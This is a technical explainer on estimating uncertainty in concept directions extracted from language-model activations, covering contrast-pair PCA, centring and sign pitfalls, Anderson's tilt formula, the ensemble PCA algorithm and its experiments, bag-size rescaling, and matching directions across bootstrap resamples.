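# Bootstrap error bars for concept directions: ensemble PCA applied to neural network activations

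## What is a concept direction, and what would its error bar measure?

A concept direction is a unit vector in a neural network's activation space that researchers take to represent a concept, such as honesty or refusal. They use these vectors to monitor language models, by measuring how far a model's internal state lies along the vector, and to steer them, by adding a multiple of the vector to that state as the model runs. A common way to find the vector is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Researchers run PCA on activations from a limited set of prompts, and a different set would give a somewhat different vector. Ensemble PCA is one way to estimate this uncertainty. It repeats PCA on many random resamples of the data, clusters the resulting directions, and estimates the uncertainty from their spread.

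### Activations, PCA and the bootstrap

A language model passes text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it holds a vector of typically several thousand numbers, called the activation. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, survey the evidence and separate a weak form of the hypothesis (some features are linear) from a strong form (all are). They find much more support for the weak form, and cite a case where probing found a highly non-linear encoding of a game's board state. So any claim that a particular concept has a direction needs its own evidence.

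PCA is easiest to follow with two coordinates. Suppose the covariance matrix of some data has the rows (5, 2) and (2, 2). The diagonal entries are the variances of the two coordinates, and the positive off-diagonal entry means that the coordinates tend to rise together. The largest variance in any direction is 6, along the unit vector (2, 1)/√5. The variance along the perpendicular vector (1, −2)/√5 is 1. These two vectors are the principal directions, or eigenvectors, of the matrix. Multiplying the matrix by an eigenvector only rescales it, so (2, 1) becomes (12, 6), which is six times as long. The variances 6 and 1 are the eigenvalues, and the difference between them, 5, is the eigenvalue gap. The same definitions apply to real activations, whose covariance matrix has thousands of rows.

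The bootstrap uses a single sample to estimate how much a statistic would vary from sample to sample. From 100 rows of data, the researcher draws 100 rows at random with replacement, so some rows appear more than once and about 37, on average, do not appear at all. The researcher recomputes the statistic on this resample and repeats the whole process, perhaps a thousand times. The method assumes that a resample differs from the sample roughly as the sample differs from the population. If so, the spread of the recomputed values around the original value should approximate the spread of estimates from different samples around the true value. This works only if the resampling imitates how the data arose. Drawing single rows treats every row as an independent draw, which is doubtful when, for instance, several rows are tokens from the same prompt.

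### Extracting a direction from contrast pairs

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, describe a method that later work still adapts. To find an honesty direction, they gave a chat model the same statement under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other to pretend to be a dishonest one. These two prompts form a contrast pair, which differs mainly in whether the concept is present. They recorded the activations for both prompts, subtracted one from the other, normalised the difference, and ran PCA on the differences from all the pairs. Subtraction cancels much of what the two prompts share, such as the topic of the statement, so the concept has a better chance of being the largest remaining source of variation. The first principal direction is their "reading vector", and its dot product with a new activation is that activation's score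 for the concept. They typically used 5 to 128 pairs.

In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied the recipe to far more data. They had found that a reasoning model's shortest answers tended to open with "To" or "First" and its longest with "Okay" or "Alright", and that forcing the opening word "To" made the reasoning several times shorter. They used this to generate a fast and a slow solution to the same problem, and obtained about 6,000 usable pairs from the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. They took the activation at the last token of an opening segment of each solution and ran PCA on the differences from 4,000 randomly chosen pairs. They tested the direction on the other 2,000, and in the late layers they chose for steering, it separated fast from slow almost perfectly.

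PCA has two main alternatives. The first is the difference of means, which is the average activation over positive prompts minus the average over negative ones. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses this method. The second is a linear classifier, which learns the weights that best separate positive from negative activations. Its weight vector is the direction.

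### The centring trap and the missing sign

Standard PCA first subtracts the mean of the data. If every row is "positive minus negative", that mean is the average effect of the concept, which is what the researcher wants. Subtracting it leaves only the variation in the differences from one pair to the next.

Suppose the average difference is (3, 0), and individual differences scatter around it with variance 1 along the first coordinate and 4 along the second. Centred PCA subtracts the average and uses only the scatter, so it returns (0, 1), which is at right angles to the average difference. If we reverse the order of subtraction in a random half of the pairs, the rows form two clouds, one around (3, 0) and one around (−3, 0). Their overall mean is near zero, so centring removes almost nothing. The variance is now 1 + 3² = 10 along the first coordinate and still 4 along the second, so PCA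 returns (1, 0).

Published methods mix the signs in several ways. For functions such as honesty, Zou and colleagues alternated the sign between successive differences. Lin and colleagues reversed exactly half of their pairs. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes multiplying each difference by a random +1 or −1. One of the two PCA variants in the toolkit of *EasySteer* (2025) subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, so every pair contributes half its difference once with each sign. Random signs rarely balance exactly, so centring still removes a share of the concept's contribution. That share averages 1/n for n pairs, which is a fifth with 5 pairs and under one percent with 128. Exact balancing avoids this loss in the original data, but a bootstrap resample of the pairs upsets the balance again, so the loss affects very small sets either way.

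Mixing the order does not guarantee that PCA finds the mean direction. If the average difference in the example were (1.5, 0), the first coordinate would have variance 1 + 2.25 = 3.25, still less than the second coordinate's 4, and PCA would again return (0, 1). *Large Signal Libraries* (2026), a finance paper whose algebra is general, gives the exact condition under which PCA without centring returns the mean direction. The data must have more energy (average squared length) along the mean direction than along any direction perpendicular to it, and variation along the mean direction must be uncorrelated with variation across it. If the second requirement fails, PCA returns a direction tilted away from the mean direction.

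He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, measured how much of the mean difference PCA captures after centring, using pairs that contrast an unnecessary tool call with a direct answer. The first eight principal directions of the centred differences contained 79.6% of the mean difference's squared length for Gemma-3-4B, 62.1% for Qwen3-4B and 43.0% for Llama-3.2-3B. Any one of these directions can contain no more than all eight do. Adding the mean back in the Llama model raised the accuracy of its tool decisions from 65.6% to 66.8%, and the share of necessary tool calls it still made from 94.0% to 97.5%. These gains are modest and come from one model and one task. He and colleagues centre by default because the mean difference also contains features of format and tone that every pair shares.

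The trap also affects how to read a well-known comparison. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, steered a Llama chat model on seven behaviours and found that the difference of means beat PCA on all of them. On corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), the difference of means scored 90% and PCA 68%, and the PCA direction was nearly at right angles to the one that separated positive from negative examples. But they define PCA of differences with every row as positive minus negative, and remark that if all the differences were identical, there would be no variance for PCA to capture. With the alternating signs of the 2023 recipe, PCA would recover that shared difference exactly. The missing sign mixing therefore probably explains part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it. PCA on the pooled activations, where the contrast between positive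 and negative examples survives centring, scored 62%, because the prompts vary more in other respects than in the concept.

PCA also leaves the sign of a direction undetermined. It maximises the average squared projection onto a vector, and squaring gives the same value for a vector and its negative. *Directional Nonlinear Principal Components* (2026) describes components as "defined up to a sign". PCA therefore finds a line but doesn't determine which end means "honest". Researchers settle this afterwards with labels, usually by flipping the vector if the positive examples score lower on average than the negative ones. Two bootstrap resamples can return almost the same line with opposite signs, and a naive average of the two vectors would be close to zero, so any bootstrap of PCA has to account for sign flips before it measures spread.

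### What the error bar is about

A forward pass (one run of the model over the text) normally produces the same activations every time for a given prompt, apart from small rounding differences. A researcher who repeats the extraction on the same 100 pairs gets the same direction, so an error bar built from such repetitions would have almost no width. The randomness that matters comes from which prompts are in the data. When the model writes part of the text, as in the study by Lin and colleagues, sampling the wording adds more randomness.

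To define an error bar, the researcher therefore has to specify a population of prompts. The population direction is the direction the same procedure would find with unlimited prompts from that population, and the error is the angle between it and the direction actually found. Everything the procedure holds fixed (the model, layer, token position, template wording and normalisation) is part of the population direction's definition, so the error bar does not cover changes in these choices.

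Researchers can easily leave the population vague. For the thinking-speed direction, it could be MATH training problems that yield usable fast and slow solutions, competition mathematics in general, or every request a user might make. A bootstrap on the 4,000 pairs would give the same interval for all three, but the interval is justified only for the first, because the pairs are a random sample from that population alone. The problem is worse with very small sets. One of the sources Zou and colleagues used to extract a truthfulness direction was a set of five examples written by a language model, and it is not obvious what population those five are a random sample of.

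### How large the error is

For independent Gaussian rows there is a classical answer, which *Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning* (2009) restates with a proof and credits to the statistician T. W. Anderson. Write v₁, v₂ and so on for the population's principal directions and λ₁, λ₂ and so on for the variances along them. PCA on a sample of n rows returns an estimate of vₖ that tilts slightly towards each of the others. To first order, meaning that smaller terms drop out as n grows, the tilt towards vᵢ averages zero and has variance

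λₖλᵢ / (n(λₖ − λᵢ)²)

Here n is the number of independent rows, which for a concept direction is the number of contrast pairs. λₖ is the variance along the direction the researcher wants, and λᵢ is the variance along the competing direction. The square root of the expression is the typical size of the tilt, which is roughly an angle in radians when it is small.

The formula comes from dividing sampling noise by the difference between two variances. In the coordinates of the true principal directions, the population covariance matrix is diagonal. In a finite sample, however, the coordinates along vₖ and vᵢ are slightly correlated by chance, and their sample covariance has variance λₖλᵢ/n. This chance covariance tilts the estimated direction from vₖ towards vᵢ, and the tilt is smaller when the variances along the two directions are further apart. If the variances were equal, every direction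 in the plane of vₖ and vᵢ would have the same variance, and sampling noise alone would determine which one PCA returned.

The covariance matrix from the start of the section had variances 6 and 1. The table keeps their sum at 7, sets n to 100, and narrows the gap between them.

| Variances | Typical spurious covariance | Gap | Typical tilt | Approximate angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 1 | 0.24 | 5 | 0.05 | 3° |
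| 4 and 3 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 | 20° |
| 3.6 and 3.4 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 1.75 | formula fails |

Between the last two rows, the noise hardly changes, but the gap shrinks fivefold and the tilt grows fivefold, to a value too large for a component of a unit vector. The first-order approximation fails here, and we can conclude only that 100 rows do not determine the direction. The number of pairs, n, matters less than the gap because the typical tilt is inversely proportional to the square root of n. Going from 5 pairs to 128, the range in the 2023 recipe, shrinks the tilt about fivefold.

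With many coordinates, the tilts towards all the other directions add up, so directions of small variance can matter if there are enough of them. If the leading direction has variance 6 and 1,000 minor directions have variance 0.05 each, then with 100 rows each minor direction contributes less than 0.0001 to the expected squared error, but together they contribute about 0.085, an angle of roughly 17°. This estimate is itself an extrapolation, because the theorem holds the number of coordinates fixed while n grows. *Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning* warns that Anderson's results do not apply when the two are comparable in size. A hundred or so pairs in a space of several thousand dimensions is well outside the range where the theorem can safely be used.

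The Gaussian assumption is easier to relax. *A Geometric Analysis of PCA* (2025) proves that the errors are still approximately normal in large samples, given an eigenvalue gap and a condition on the moments of the data. The average of xₖ²xᵢ² replaces the product λₖλᵢ in the numerator, where xₖ and xᵢ are a row's centred coordinates along the two directions, and the gap stays in the denominator. If a few unusual pairs produce differences that are large along both directions, this average exceeds λₖλᵢ and the Gaussian formula understates the error. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) also traces the same limiting laws to the error in the sample covariance matrix.

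### Stability, accuracy and meaning

A bootstrap directly measures stability, which is how much the direction moves when the researcher resamples the data. Inferring accuracy, or closeness to the population direction, from stability takes further assumptions. For example, suppose a researcher copies each of 100 contrast pairs ten times and bootstraps the 1,000 rows as if they were independent. The spread of the resampled directions will shrink by a factor of about three, but the estimate will be the same and no closer to the population direction.

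More data does not settle whether the direction represents the concept. In the example of the centring trap, unlimited pairs would make centred PCA converge on (0, 1). The estimate would be perfectly stable and accurate for its own population direction, but would contain nothing of the average difference between honest and dishonest prompts. Zou and colleagues say that reading a direction off activations gives only evidence of correlation. For stronger conclusions, they recommend stimulating or suppressing the activity along the direction, removing it, or removing it and putting it back, and observing how the model's behaviour changes. Lin and colleagues used the first of these methods on a 7-billion-parameter model. Pushing it strongly towards fast thinking cut its average answer on 500 MATH problems from about 3,400 tokens to 1,400, and its accuracy fell from 92.9% to 81.1%. Pushing it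 the other way lengthened the answers to about 4,500 tokens. This is decent evidence that the direction has something to do with length and deliberation, and it could not have come from bootstrapping the 4,000 pairs.

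## How does ensemble PCA compute its uncertainty estimates?

*Ensemble Principal Component Analysis* (Dorabiala, Aravkin and Kutz, 2023) introduces EPCA, a procedure meant to fix two weaknesses of PCA. A few corrupted rows can greatly shift a principal direction, and PCA gives no indication of how uncertain that direction is. EPCA runs PCA on many bags, which are bootstrap resamples of a size the researcher chooses. It averages the matching directions across bags to make the estimate less sensitive to outliers, and it uses their spread as the error bar. Reducing sensitivity to outliers and estimating uncertainty call for different bag sizes, so an EPCA interval is easy to misread.

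### The algorithm

The data have N rows, for example one per contrast pair. The researcher chooses the number of bags B, the bag size n and the number of directions d, and then proceeds as follows.

1. Subtract the mean of the full data set from every row.
2. Draw B bags, each consisting of n rows picked at random with replacement.
3. Run PCA on each bag, and keep the d leading directions and their eigenvalues.
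4. Put all the directions in one list and add the reflection (the negative) of each, with the same eigenvalue as the original. The list now holds 2Bd vectors.
5. Run k-means clustering on the list with 2d clusters. K-means starts from 2d provisional centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.
6. The clusters should form mirror-image pairs. Keep one cluster from each pair and rescale its mean to length one. This is an estimated direction, and the average of its members' eigenvalues is the estimated variance along it. Rank the d directions by that average.
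7. Measure the uncertainty by the spread of the vectors within each cluster.

In the last step, Dorabiala and colleagues compute percentile intervals. *Robust Approaches for Unsupervised Learning* (Dorabiala, 2023), a doctoral dissertation with a chapter on EPCA, defines such an interval as the central part of the bootstrap distribution. To get a 95% interval for one coordinate of a direction, the researcher sorts that coordinate's values across the bags and cuts off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

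The reflections are needed because PCA doesn't determine the sign of a direction. More commonly, signs are fixed as in *Fast, Exact Bootstrap Principal Component Analysis for p > 1 million* (Fisher, Caffo and colleagues, 2014), which compares each resampled direction with the full-data direction of the same rank and flips it if the dot product is negative. This handles signs but not changes of order, which happen when the full data's second direction has more variance than the first in a resample. EPCA handles both and needs no reference direction from the full data, which helps if outliers have corrupted that direction. But its k-means step can group directions wrongly, especially when eigenvalues are close.

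The algorithm centres the full data once, but a figure in Dorabiala's dissertation shows each bag being centred again, as most PCA software does by default. For contrast pairs with balanced signs, centring only once is slightly better, because centring each bag again brings back the 1/n loss from unbalanced signs, where n is now the bag size.

### An example with four bags

Suppose the data have two coordinates, d is 2, and four bags give these results.

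| Bag | First direction | Variance | Second direction | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.96, 0.28) | 4.4 | (−0.28, 0.96) | 2.8 |
| 2 | (−0.96, 0.28) | 4.1 | (0.28, 0.96) | 3.0 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 3.6 | (1, 0) | 3.4 |
| 4 | (0.8, 0.6) | 4.1 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 2.6 |

The first direction in bag 2 has its sign flipped. Negating it gives (0.96, −0.28), which is close to the first direction in bag 1. The directions in bag 3 are in swapped order because the vertical direction happened to have more variance in that resample. Averaging the four first directions without correcting these problems would give (0.2, 0.54), which is about 70° from the horizontal, although three of the four are within 37° of the horizontal.

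EPCA combines the eight directions with their eight reflections and uses k-means to sort the 16 vectors into four clusters, which point roughly right, left, up and down. The right-hand cluster contains the first direction of bag 1, the reflected first direction of bag 2, the *second* direction of bag 3 and the first direction of bag 4. Their mean is (0.93, 0.15), which has length 0.94 and becomes (0.99, 0.16) when rescaled to length one. Their eigenvalues, 4.4, 4.1, 3.4 and 4.1, average 4.0. The upward cluster gives (−0.16, 0.99) with an average eigenvalue of 3.0, so it ranks second. The other two clusters are mirror images of these and add no information.

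The four members of the right-hand cluster lie 7°, 25°, 9° and 28° from the reported direction. EPCA computes its error bar from this spread, although four bags are far too few for a 95% interval.

### The 2006 forerunner

Dorabiala and colleagues credit *Outlier Resistant PCA Ensembles* (Gabrys, Baruque and Corchado, 2006) with the idea of using resampling to make PCA resist outliers. Its experiments used an artificial three-dimensional data set, with 118 points in an elongated cloud and 8 outliers displaced to one side. Gabrys and colleagues drew ten subsets of 30 points without replacement and ran PCA on each. They grouped similar directions by their dot products and averaged only the largest group. Seven of the ten subsets gave similar first directions, and in the other three the first and second directions were swapped. With subsets of 50 points, eight of the ten gave similar first directions.

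Gabrys and colleagues explained this result by saying that an infrequent outlier falls into only a minority of the subsets. That can't be quite right here, because with 8 outliers among 126 points, about nine in ten subsets of 30 contain at least one. The majority was probably right because most subsets had too few outliers to change the direction much. They also compared the ensemble with PCA on single subsets rather than on all 126 points, so the experiment is weak evidence that an ensemble beats ordinary PCA.

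In the 2006 method, Gabrys and colleagues treated a wide spread as a sign that the data contained outliers. Across the subsets of 30, the first direction's share of the variance ranged from 68% to 72% without outliers and from 49% to 69% with them. EPCA uses the spread as a confidence interval, which is a stronger claim. It also draws with replacement and replaces the vote with k-means. A bag with swapped directions, which would have lost the vote in 2006, now contributes to the correct clusters. But k-means assigns every vector to some cluster, so a stray direction that resembles none of the others still enters an average.

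### What the experiments measured

Dorabiala and colleagues tested EPCA on seven data sets, none of which contains neural activations. The smallest was a table of iris measurements with 140 rows and 4 columns. The others were wine measurements, breast cancer measurements, a synthetic wave, images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1 (as two data sets), and sea surface temperatures with 1,726 rows and 64,800 columns. They used 100 bags on every data set. They compared EPCA with ordinary PCA and with robust PCA, which splits the data into a low-rank part and a sparse part that it treats as corruption.

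They corrupted the data in four ways. Sparse noise replaced a small share of entries with a large constant. Two kinds of white noise, uniform and Gaussian, added a small random amount to every entry. They also made outliers by multiplying some rows by a constant. The error was the length of the difference between the estimated direction and the "true" one, as a percentage of the true one's length. For unit vectors with matching signs, an error of 10% is an angle of about 6°, and 100% is 60°.

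The main comparison used 100 corrupted copies of each data set for each type of noise, with the noise level fixed. Dorabiala's dissertation ranks the methods by median error on each data set. The table shows how many data sets each method ranked first on.

| Corruption | Direction | EPCA | Robust PCA | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse noise | first | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Sparse noise | second | 2 | 5 | 0 |
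| White noise (both kinds) | first and second | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Outliers (5% of rows, multiplied by 5) | first | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Outliers (5% of rows, multiplied by 5) | second | 7 | 0 | 0 |

For each direction, one of the sparse-noise tests in which EPCA did best used the sea surface data, where robust PCA did not finish within the 120-second limit. EPCA's running time on that data was within an order of magnitude of PCA's.

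A second set of experiments varied the amount of corruption. EPCA had the lowest average error when outliers made up at most 15% of the rows, almost regardless of their size. The dissertation notes one exception: PCA did better on both directions when 1% of the rows were doubled in size. Above 15%, EPCA lost its lead on the first direction. Under every type of noise, individual EPCA runs were sometimes far worse than the median. The dissertation suggests that this happened because some bags contained unusually heavy corruption.

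The result looks solid for this kind of outlier, but two features of the design make it less general. First, Dorabiala and colleagues matched EPCA's settings to the known type of noise, using smaller bags for outliers and larger bags for the other types. They ran robust PCA with one fixed setting of its main parameter, and they acknowledge that this may explain its poor results on missing entries. Second, multiplying a row by a constant to create an outlier changes the row's length, so scaling every contrast-pair difference to the same length would remove much of this problem before EPCA runs.

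More importantly for error bars, the "true" direction was the one that ordinary PCA found on the same rows before corruption. The experiments therefore measure how well each method undoes the corruption of a particular data set, not how far its direction is from the population direction. This choice also helps explain why PCA won on white noise. As the noise approaches zero, PCA's error goes to zero by definition, while EPCA still has some error from the random choice of bags.

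The evidence for the intervals is much thinner. Dorabiala and colleagues show them only for the wave data, in three runs on clean data and three on data with 5% of the rows multiplied by 10. The intervals were narrow on the clean data and wider on the corrupted data, as they should be. On the corrupted data, EPCA came close to the true directions in two of the three runs. The three runs used the same rows and differed only in their random choices, so they can't show how often an interval would contain the true value in a new study. Measuring that would require many fresh data sets from a known population. Fisher and colleagues did this for the ordinary bootstrap, with 1,000 simulated data sets in each setting, but Dorabiala and colleagues did not measure coverage for EPCA. They cite theory suggesting that the bootstrap is of little use for PCA unless a few large eigenvalues are well separated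 from the rest.

### Reading a percentile interval for a direction

A direction in activation space has thousands of coordinates, and each percentile interval describes only one of them. Even if every interval had exactly 95% coverage, an average of 200 out of 4,000 coordinates would lie outside their intervals. Fisher and colleagues warn that a band built from such intervals is not guaranteed to contain the whole direction in 95% of samples. They also warn that most vectors inside the band do not have length one, so they are not possible directions.

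The intervals are also off-centre for large coordinates. Suppose the full-data direction is (1, 0, 0, …) and each bag's direction tilts away from it by roughly 20°. The first coordinate is then about 0.94 in every bag, so its percentile interval excludes the full-data value of 1. EPCA corrects the estimate by rescaling the cluster's mean to length one, but it computes the percentile intervals from the separate bags, so they remain shifted toward zero.

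For a concept direction, a single angle is more useful. Fisher and colleagues describe a "confidence cone", which they credit to earlier statisticians. The researcher takes the absolute dot product of each resampled direction with the full-data direction and finds the threshold that 95% of the resamples exceed. The cone contains every unit vector whose dot product with the full-data direction is at least that threshold. If the threshold is 0.95, the cone extends about 18° from its axis.

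Either kind of interval needs more bags than the 100 in the experiments, because only two or three of 100 bags lie beyond each end of a 95% percentile interval. Fisher and colleagues give 1,000 to 2,000 resamples as typical for percentile intervals, and 50 to 200 for intervals based on the mean and standard deviation. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, recommends 1,000 for rough work and 10,000 when accuracy matters. More bags make the endpoints less random, but they do not bring the centre of the distribution closer to the population direction or make up for a small sample. For the mean of five values, for instance, the bootstrap standard error is about 11% too small because of the sample size alone, however many resamples the researcher draws.

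### Why the bag size sets the width

According to Hesterberg, the bootstrap normally shows how accurate an estimate is but does not improve it, because the resampled estimates scatter around the original one. The exception is bagging, which averages over resamples to compensate for a flaw in the estimator. EPCA uses resampling both to measure accuracy and to compensate for PCA's sensitivity to outliers.

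The bags should be small to resist outliers. If 5% of the rows are outliers, a bag of n rows contains none with probability 0.95ⁿ. But the bags should have N rows for the spread of their estimates to match the error of an estimate from all N rows.

Anderson's formula for the tilt of a principal direction gives the size of the mismatch, because the variance of the tilt is inversely proportional to the number of independent rows. When a researcher draws a bag, the full data set plays the part of the population and the bag plays the part of the sample. The same formula therefore describes how far the bag's direction tilts away from the full-data direction, with n rows in place of N and the eigenvalues of the full data in place of the population's. The two sets of eigenvalues should be close if N is large, so everything except n and N cancels in the ratio, and taking the square root gives

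spread of the bags / error of the full-data estimate ≈ √(N/n)

The table applies both calculations to 1,000 rows, 5% of which are outliers in the middle column. The last column assumes clean data.

| Bag size | Share of bags without outliers | Spread relative to the full-data error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 10 |
| 50 | 8% | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | practically none | 1 |

With bags of 100, a researcher who reads the raw EPCA interval as the error of the direction would overstate that error about threefold. Bags larger than the data set would lead the researcher to understate it. Hesterberg gives the example of drawing resamples of 200 from a sample of 100. These resamples estimate how precise a sample of 200 would be, so the resulting interval would be too narrow for the actual sample.

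The raw spread describes the direction from a single bag, not the averaged direction that EPCA reports. The arithmetic is easiest for a plain mean, and small tilts behave the same way. If we draw 100 bags of 100 from 1,000 independent values with standard deviation 1, the full-sample mean has a standard error of 0.032, and the bag means scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is the raw spread. The average of the 100 bag means usually lies within about 0.01 of the full-sample mean, so its total error is √(0.032² + 0.01²), or 0.033. Averaging removes nearly all the noise from drawing bags but leaves the error from having only 1,000 values.

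Dividing the spread by the square root of the number of bags would also be wrong, because the 100 bags are not independent studies. The result, 0.01, is about three times too small. It measures only how much the average would change if the researcher ran EPCA again on the same data, and drawing more bags can make it arbitrarily small.

### Rescaling the spread, and when it works

The same problem arises in the "m-out-of-n" bootstrap, which uses resamples smaller than the data set. Jordan (2013), in *On statistics, computation and scalability*, explains that the resulting fluctuations are on the wrong scale and need an analytical correction factor. *A review of distributed statistical inference* (2023) also describes an additional correction step. The EPCA algorithm has no such step, but it is easy to add. Following *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference* (2022), the researcher multiplies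 each bag's deviation from the full-data estimate by √(n/N).

Suppose one coordinate of the full-data direction is 0.60, and the central 95% of its values across bags of 100 rows, drawn from 1,000, run from 0.44 to 0.74. The deviations from 0.60 are −0.16 and +0.14, and multiplying them by √(100/1,000), or 0.316, gives −0.05 and +0.04. If an estimate can fall 0.05 below its target, the target can be 0.05 above the estimate, so the corrected interval extends 0.05 above 0.60 and 0.04 below it. It runs from 0.56 to 0.65, about a third of the original width. For a whole direction, rescaling the angle is simpler. If the directions from 95% of the bags lie within 19° of the full-data direction, the corrected cone extends about 6° from it.

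The correction requires the rows to be independent draws from the population; otherwise, N overstates the amount of information. It also requires the error to be shrinking in proportion to 1/√n by the time n reaches the bag size. This is approximately true when the eigenvalue gap is large compared with the sampling noise in a bag. If the gap is too small, the bags' directions scatter over a whole plane, where the typical angle between two lines is 45°. The correction would reduce this to 14°, whatever the real error was. If small bags give a wide raw spread, the researcher should therefore try larger bags before rescaling. Jordan notes that a suitable resample size is generally hard to find, because small resamples give noisy estimates and very large ones offer too few distinct subsets.

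Outliers cause a different problem, because they can make the average over small bags differ considerably from the full-data direction. This difference is why EPCA is useful, but it means that the rescaled spread is centred on the averaged direction but meant to describe the error of the full-data one. Part of the spread also comes from differences between bags with and without outliers, and that part need not shrink as 1/√n. To get an error bar for the averaged direction itself, the researcher could bootstrap the whole of EPCA by repeatedly drawing a resample of N rows, running EPCA on it, and recording the final direction. With 1,000 resamples and 100 bags in each, this takes 100,000 runs of PCA.

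If outliers are not a concern, the simplest solution is to use bags of N rows, which need no correction. This rarely takes too much computation. Every resample consists of rows from the original data, so all the resampled directions lie in a space of at most N dimensions. Fisher and colleagues rotate the data into that space once and run each PCA there. For 352 brain scans with about 3 million measurements each, this gave standard errors from 1,000 resamples in 47 minutes on a laptop, where the standard method would have taken about four days. A few hundred contrast pairs with several thousand coordinates need far less computation. However, the resampled directions cannot show any variation outside the space that the original rows span. Fisher and colleagues expect this missing variation to be small when the population varies mainly along a few directions. This needs checking for activations,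 because a hundred pairs span only a small part of a space with several thousand dimensions.

For data sets too large even for that, such as activations from millions of prompts, Jordan describes the "bag of little bootstraps". The researcher takes a small subset of the rows and repeatedly draws N rows from it with replacement. Most rows appear many times in each draw, so the computer stores the subset once, with weights. The spread across draws is on the right scale without a correction factor. The researcher does the same with other subsets and averages the resulting intervals. Each draw still contains few distinct rows, so the subset must be large enough for PCA to find roughly the right direction in it.

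## Does clustering match the right directions across resamples?

To measure spread, a researcher must first decide which vectors from different bags estimate the same direction. In the four-bag example, k-means corrected a flipped sign in one bag and swapped directions in another. *Statistical analysis of BATSE gamma-ray bursts*, an astronomy paper that bootstraps PCA, warns that near-equal eigenvalues often swap two directions but can also blend them. Blending is a harder problem because changing the sign or order of a vector halfway between two population directions cannot recover either one. The researcher can count the blending as error or rotate it away, and matching methods differ mainly in how much of it they remove.

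### A clear gap and a near-tie

For 200 independent Gaussian rows with variance 10 along one direction and 2 along another, Anderson's formula puts the typical tilt of the first direction at √(10 × 2 / (200 × 8²)) = 0.04 radians, or about 2.3°. Any sensible method will match these directions correctly. If the second variance is 9 instead, the typical tilt is √(10 × 9 / (200 × 1²)) = 0.67 radians, or about 38°.

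At 38° the formula stops being reliable, because it assumes that the tilt is small and that the sample's gap is close to the population's. With only two directions, we can work out what happens without it. Write a and b for the sample variances along the two population directions, and c for the sample covariance between them. The first sample direction lies at an angle θ from the first population direction, where

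tan 2θ = 2c / (a − b)

With true variances of 10 and 9, a − b averages 1 but has a standard deviation of about 1.3. It is negative in about 23% of samples, and PCA's first direction is then closer to the second population direction. With true variances of 10 and 2, a − b averages 8 with a standard deviation of 1.0, so it is almost never negative.

Noise also tends to make the two nearly tied eigenvalues further apart in the sample than in the population, because the difference between the sample eigenvalues, √((a − b)² + 4c²), is never negative. This difference averages about 1.9 here, although the true gap is 1. Putting sample eigenvalues of 10.5 and 8.6 into the error formula gives about 20°, roughly half the earlier figure. The inflated gap carries over to bags drawn from that sample.

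Szwagier and Pennec (2023), in *The curse of isotropy*, give a rule for deciding when to treat two eigenvalues as tied. They compare a Gaussian model with unequal eigenvalues to one with equal eigenvalues, using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The rule treats the eigenvalues as tied if their relative gap (the difference divided by the larger eigenvalue) is below a threshold that depends only on the number of rows. The threshold is 21% for 1,000 rows, and their formula gives about 37% for 200. At both sample sizes, eigenvalues of 10 and 9 (a 10% gap) count as tied, but 10 and 2 (an 80% gap) do not.

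This criterion is known to favour simple models, so the threshold may be too strict. An older rule of thumb from climate research sets it at 8.6% for 1,000 rows. Such thresholds shrink roughly as 1/√n, so it would be about 18% for 200 rows, and eigenvalues of 10 and 9 would still be tied. Close eigenvalues are also common in practice: Szwagier and Pennec applied their own threshold to standard data sets and found at least one tied pair in all but one, sometimes among the leading eigenvalues.

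### How much spread each method removes

Most alternatives to k-means compare each bag with a reference, usually the directions from the full data. Sign alignment, which Fisher and colleagues use, only flips vectors. One-to-one assignment also allows reordering, and chooses the pairing of bag and reference directions with the largest total absolute dot product. Procrustes rotation allows the most change, applying whatever rotation or reflection brings the bag's directions, taken together, as close as possible to the reference ones. According to *Bootstrap Confidence Regions for Learned Feature Embeddings* (2022), researchers often use it to align bootstrap PCAs.

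The difference between these methods is clearest when the variances are exactly equal. Szwagier and Pennec drew 25 samples from a two-dimensional Gaussian with equal variances, and the principal directions pointed all round the circle. Suppose the directions from an ensemble's bags do the same. With d = 2, EPCA uses four clusters, so k-means cuts the circle into four arcs of 90°. The directions within an arc are uniform, so their standard deviation is 90°/√12, or about 26°. Their mean resultant length, which is the length of the average of the unit vectors, is 0.90. It would be 1 if the directions were identical and near 0 if they cancelled out. EPCA then reports the middle of an arc as a direction, but the arcs' position depends only on chance and where k-means started, and no direction in the plane is better than any other.

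The same calculation for the other methods gives the following table.

| Matching method | Largest possible angle from the centre | Standard deviation | Mean resultant length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign alignment, or k-means with d = 1 | 90° | 52° | 0.64 |
| One-to-one assignment, or k-means with d = 2 | 45° | 26° | 0.90 |
| Procrustes rotation of both directions | 0° | 0° | 1.00 |

All three rows describe the same bags. One-to-one assignment hides as much of the spread as k-means does, because it too can relabel any direction more than 45° from its reference. Procrustes rotation hides all of it, because two perpendicular directions in a plane can always be rotated onto any other perpendicular pair in that plane.

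Which row is right depends on how the researcher will use the result. If they run PCA once and take the first direction as the honesty vector, any swap or blend affects that vector, so sign alignment gives the relevant spread. Reordering makes sense only if they could recognise the concept direction whatever its rank, for instance from labels. Running EPCA with d = 1 therefore seems safer for a single concept direction, at least as a check. If the spread is much wider than with d = 2, matching with d = 2 masked a near-tie.

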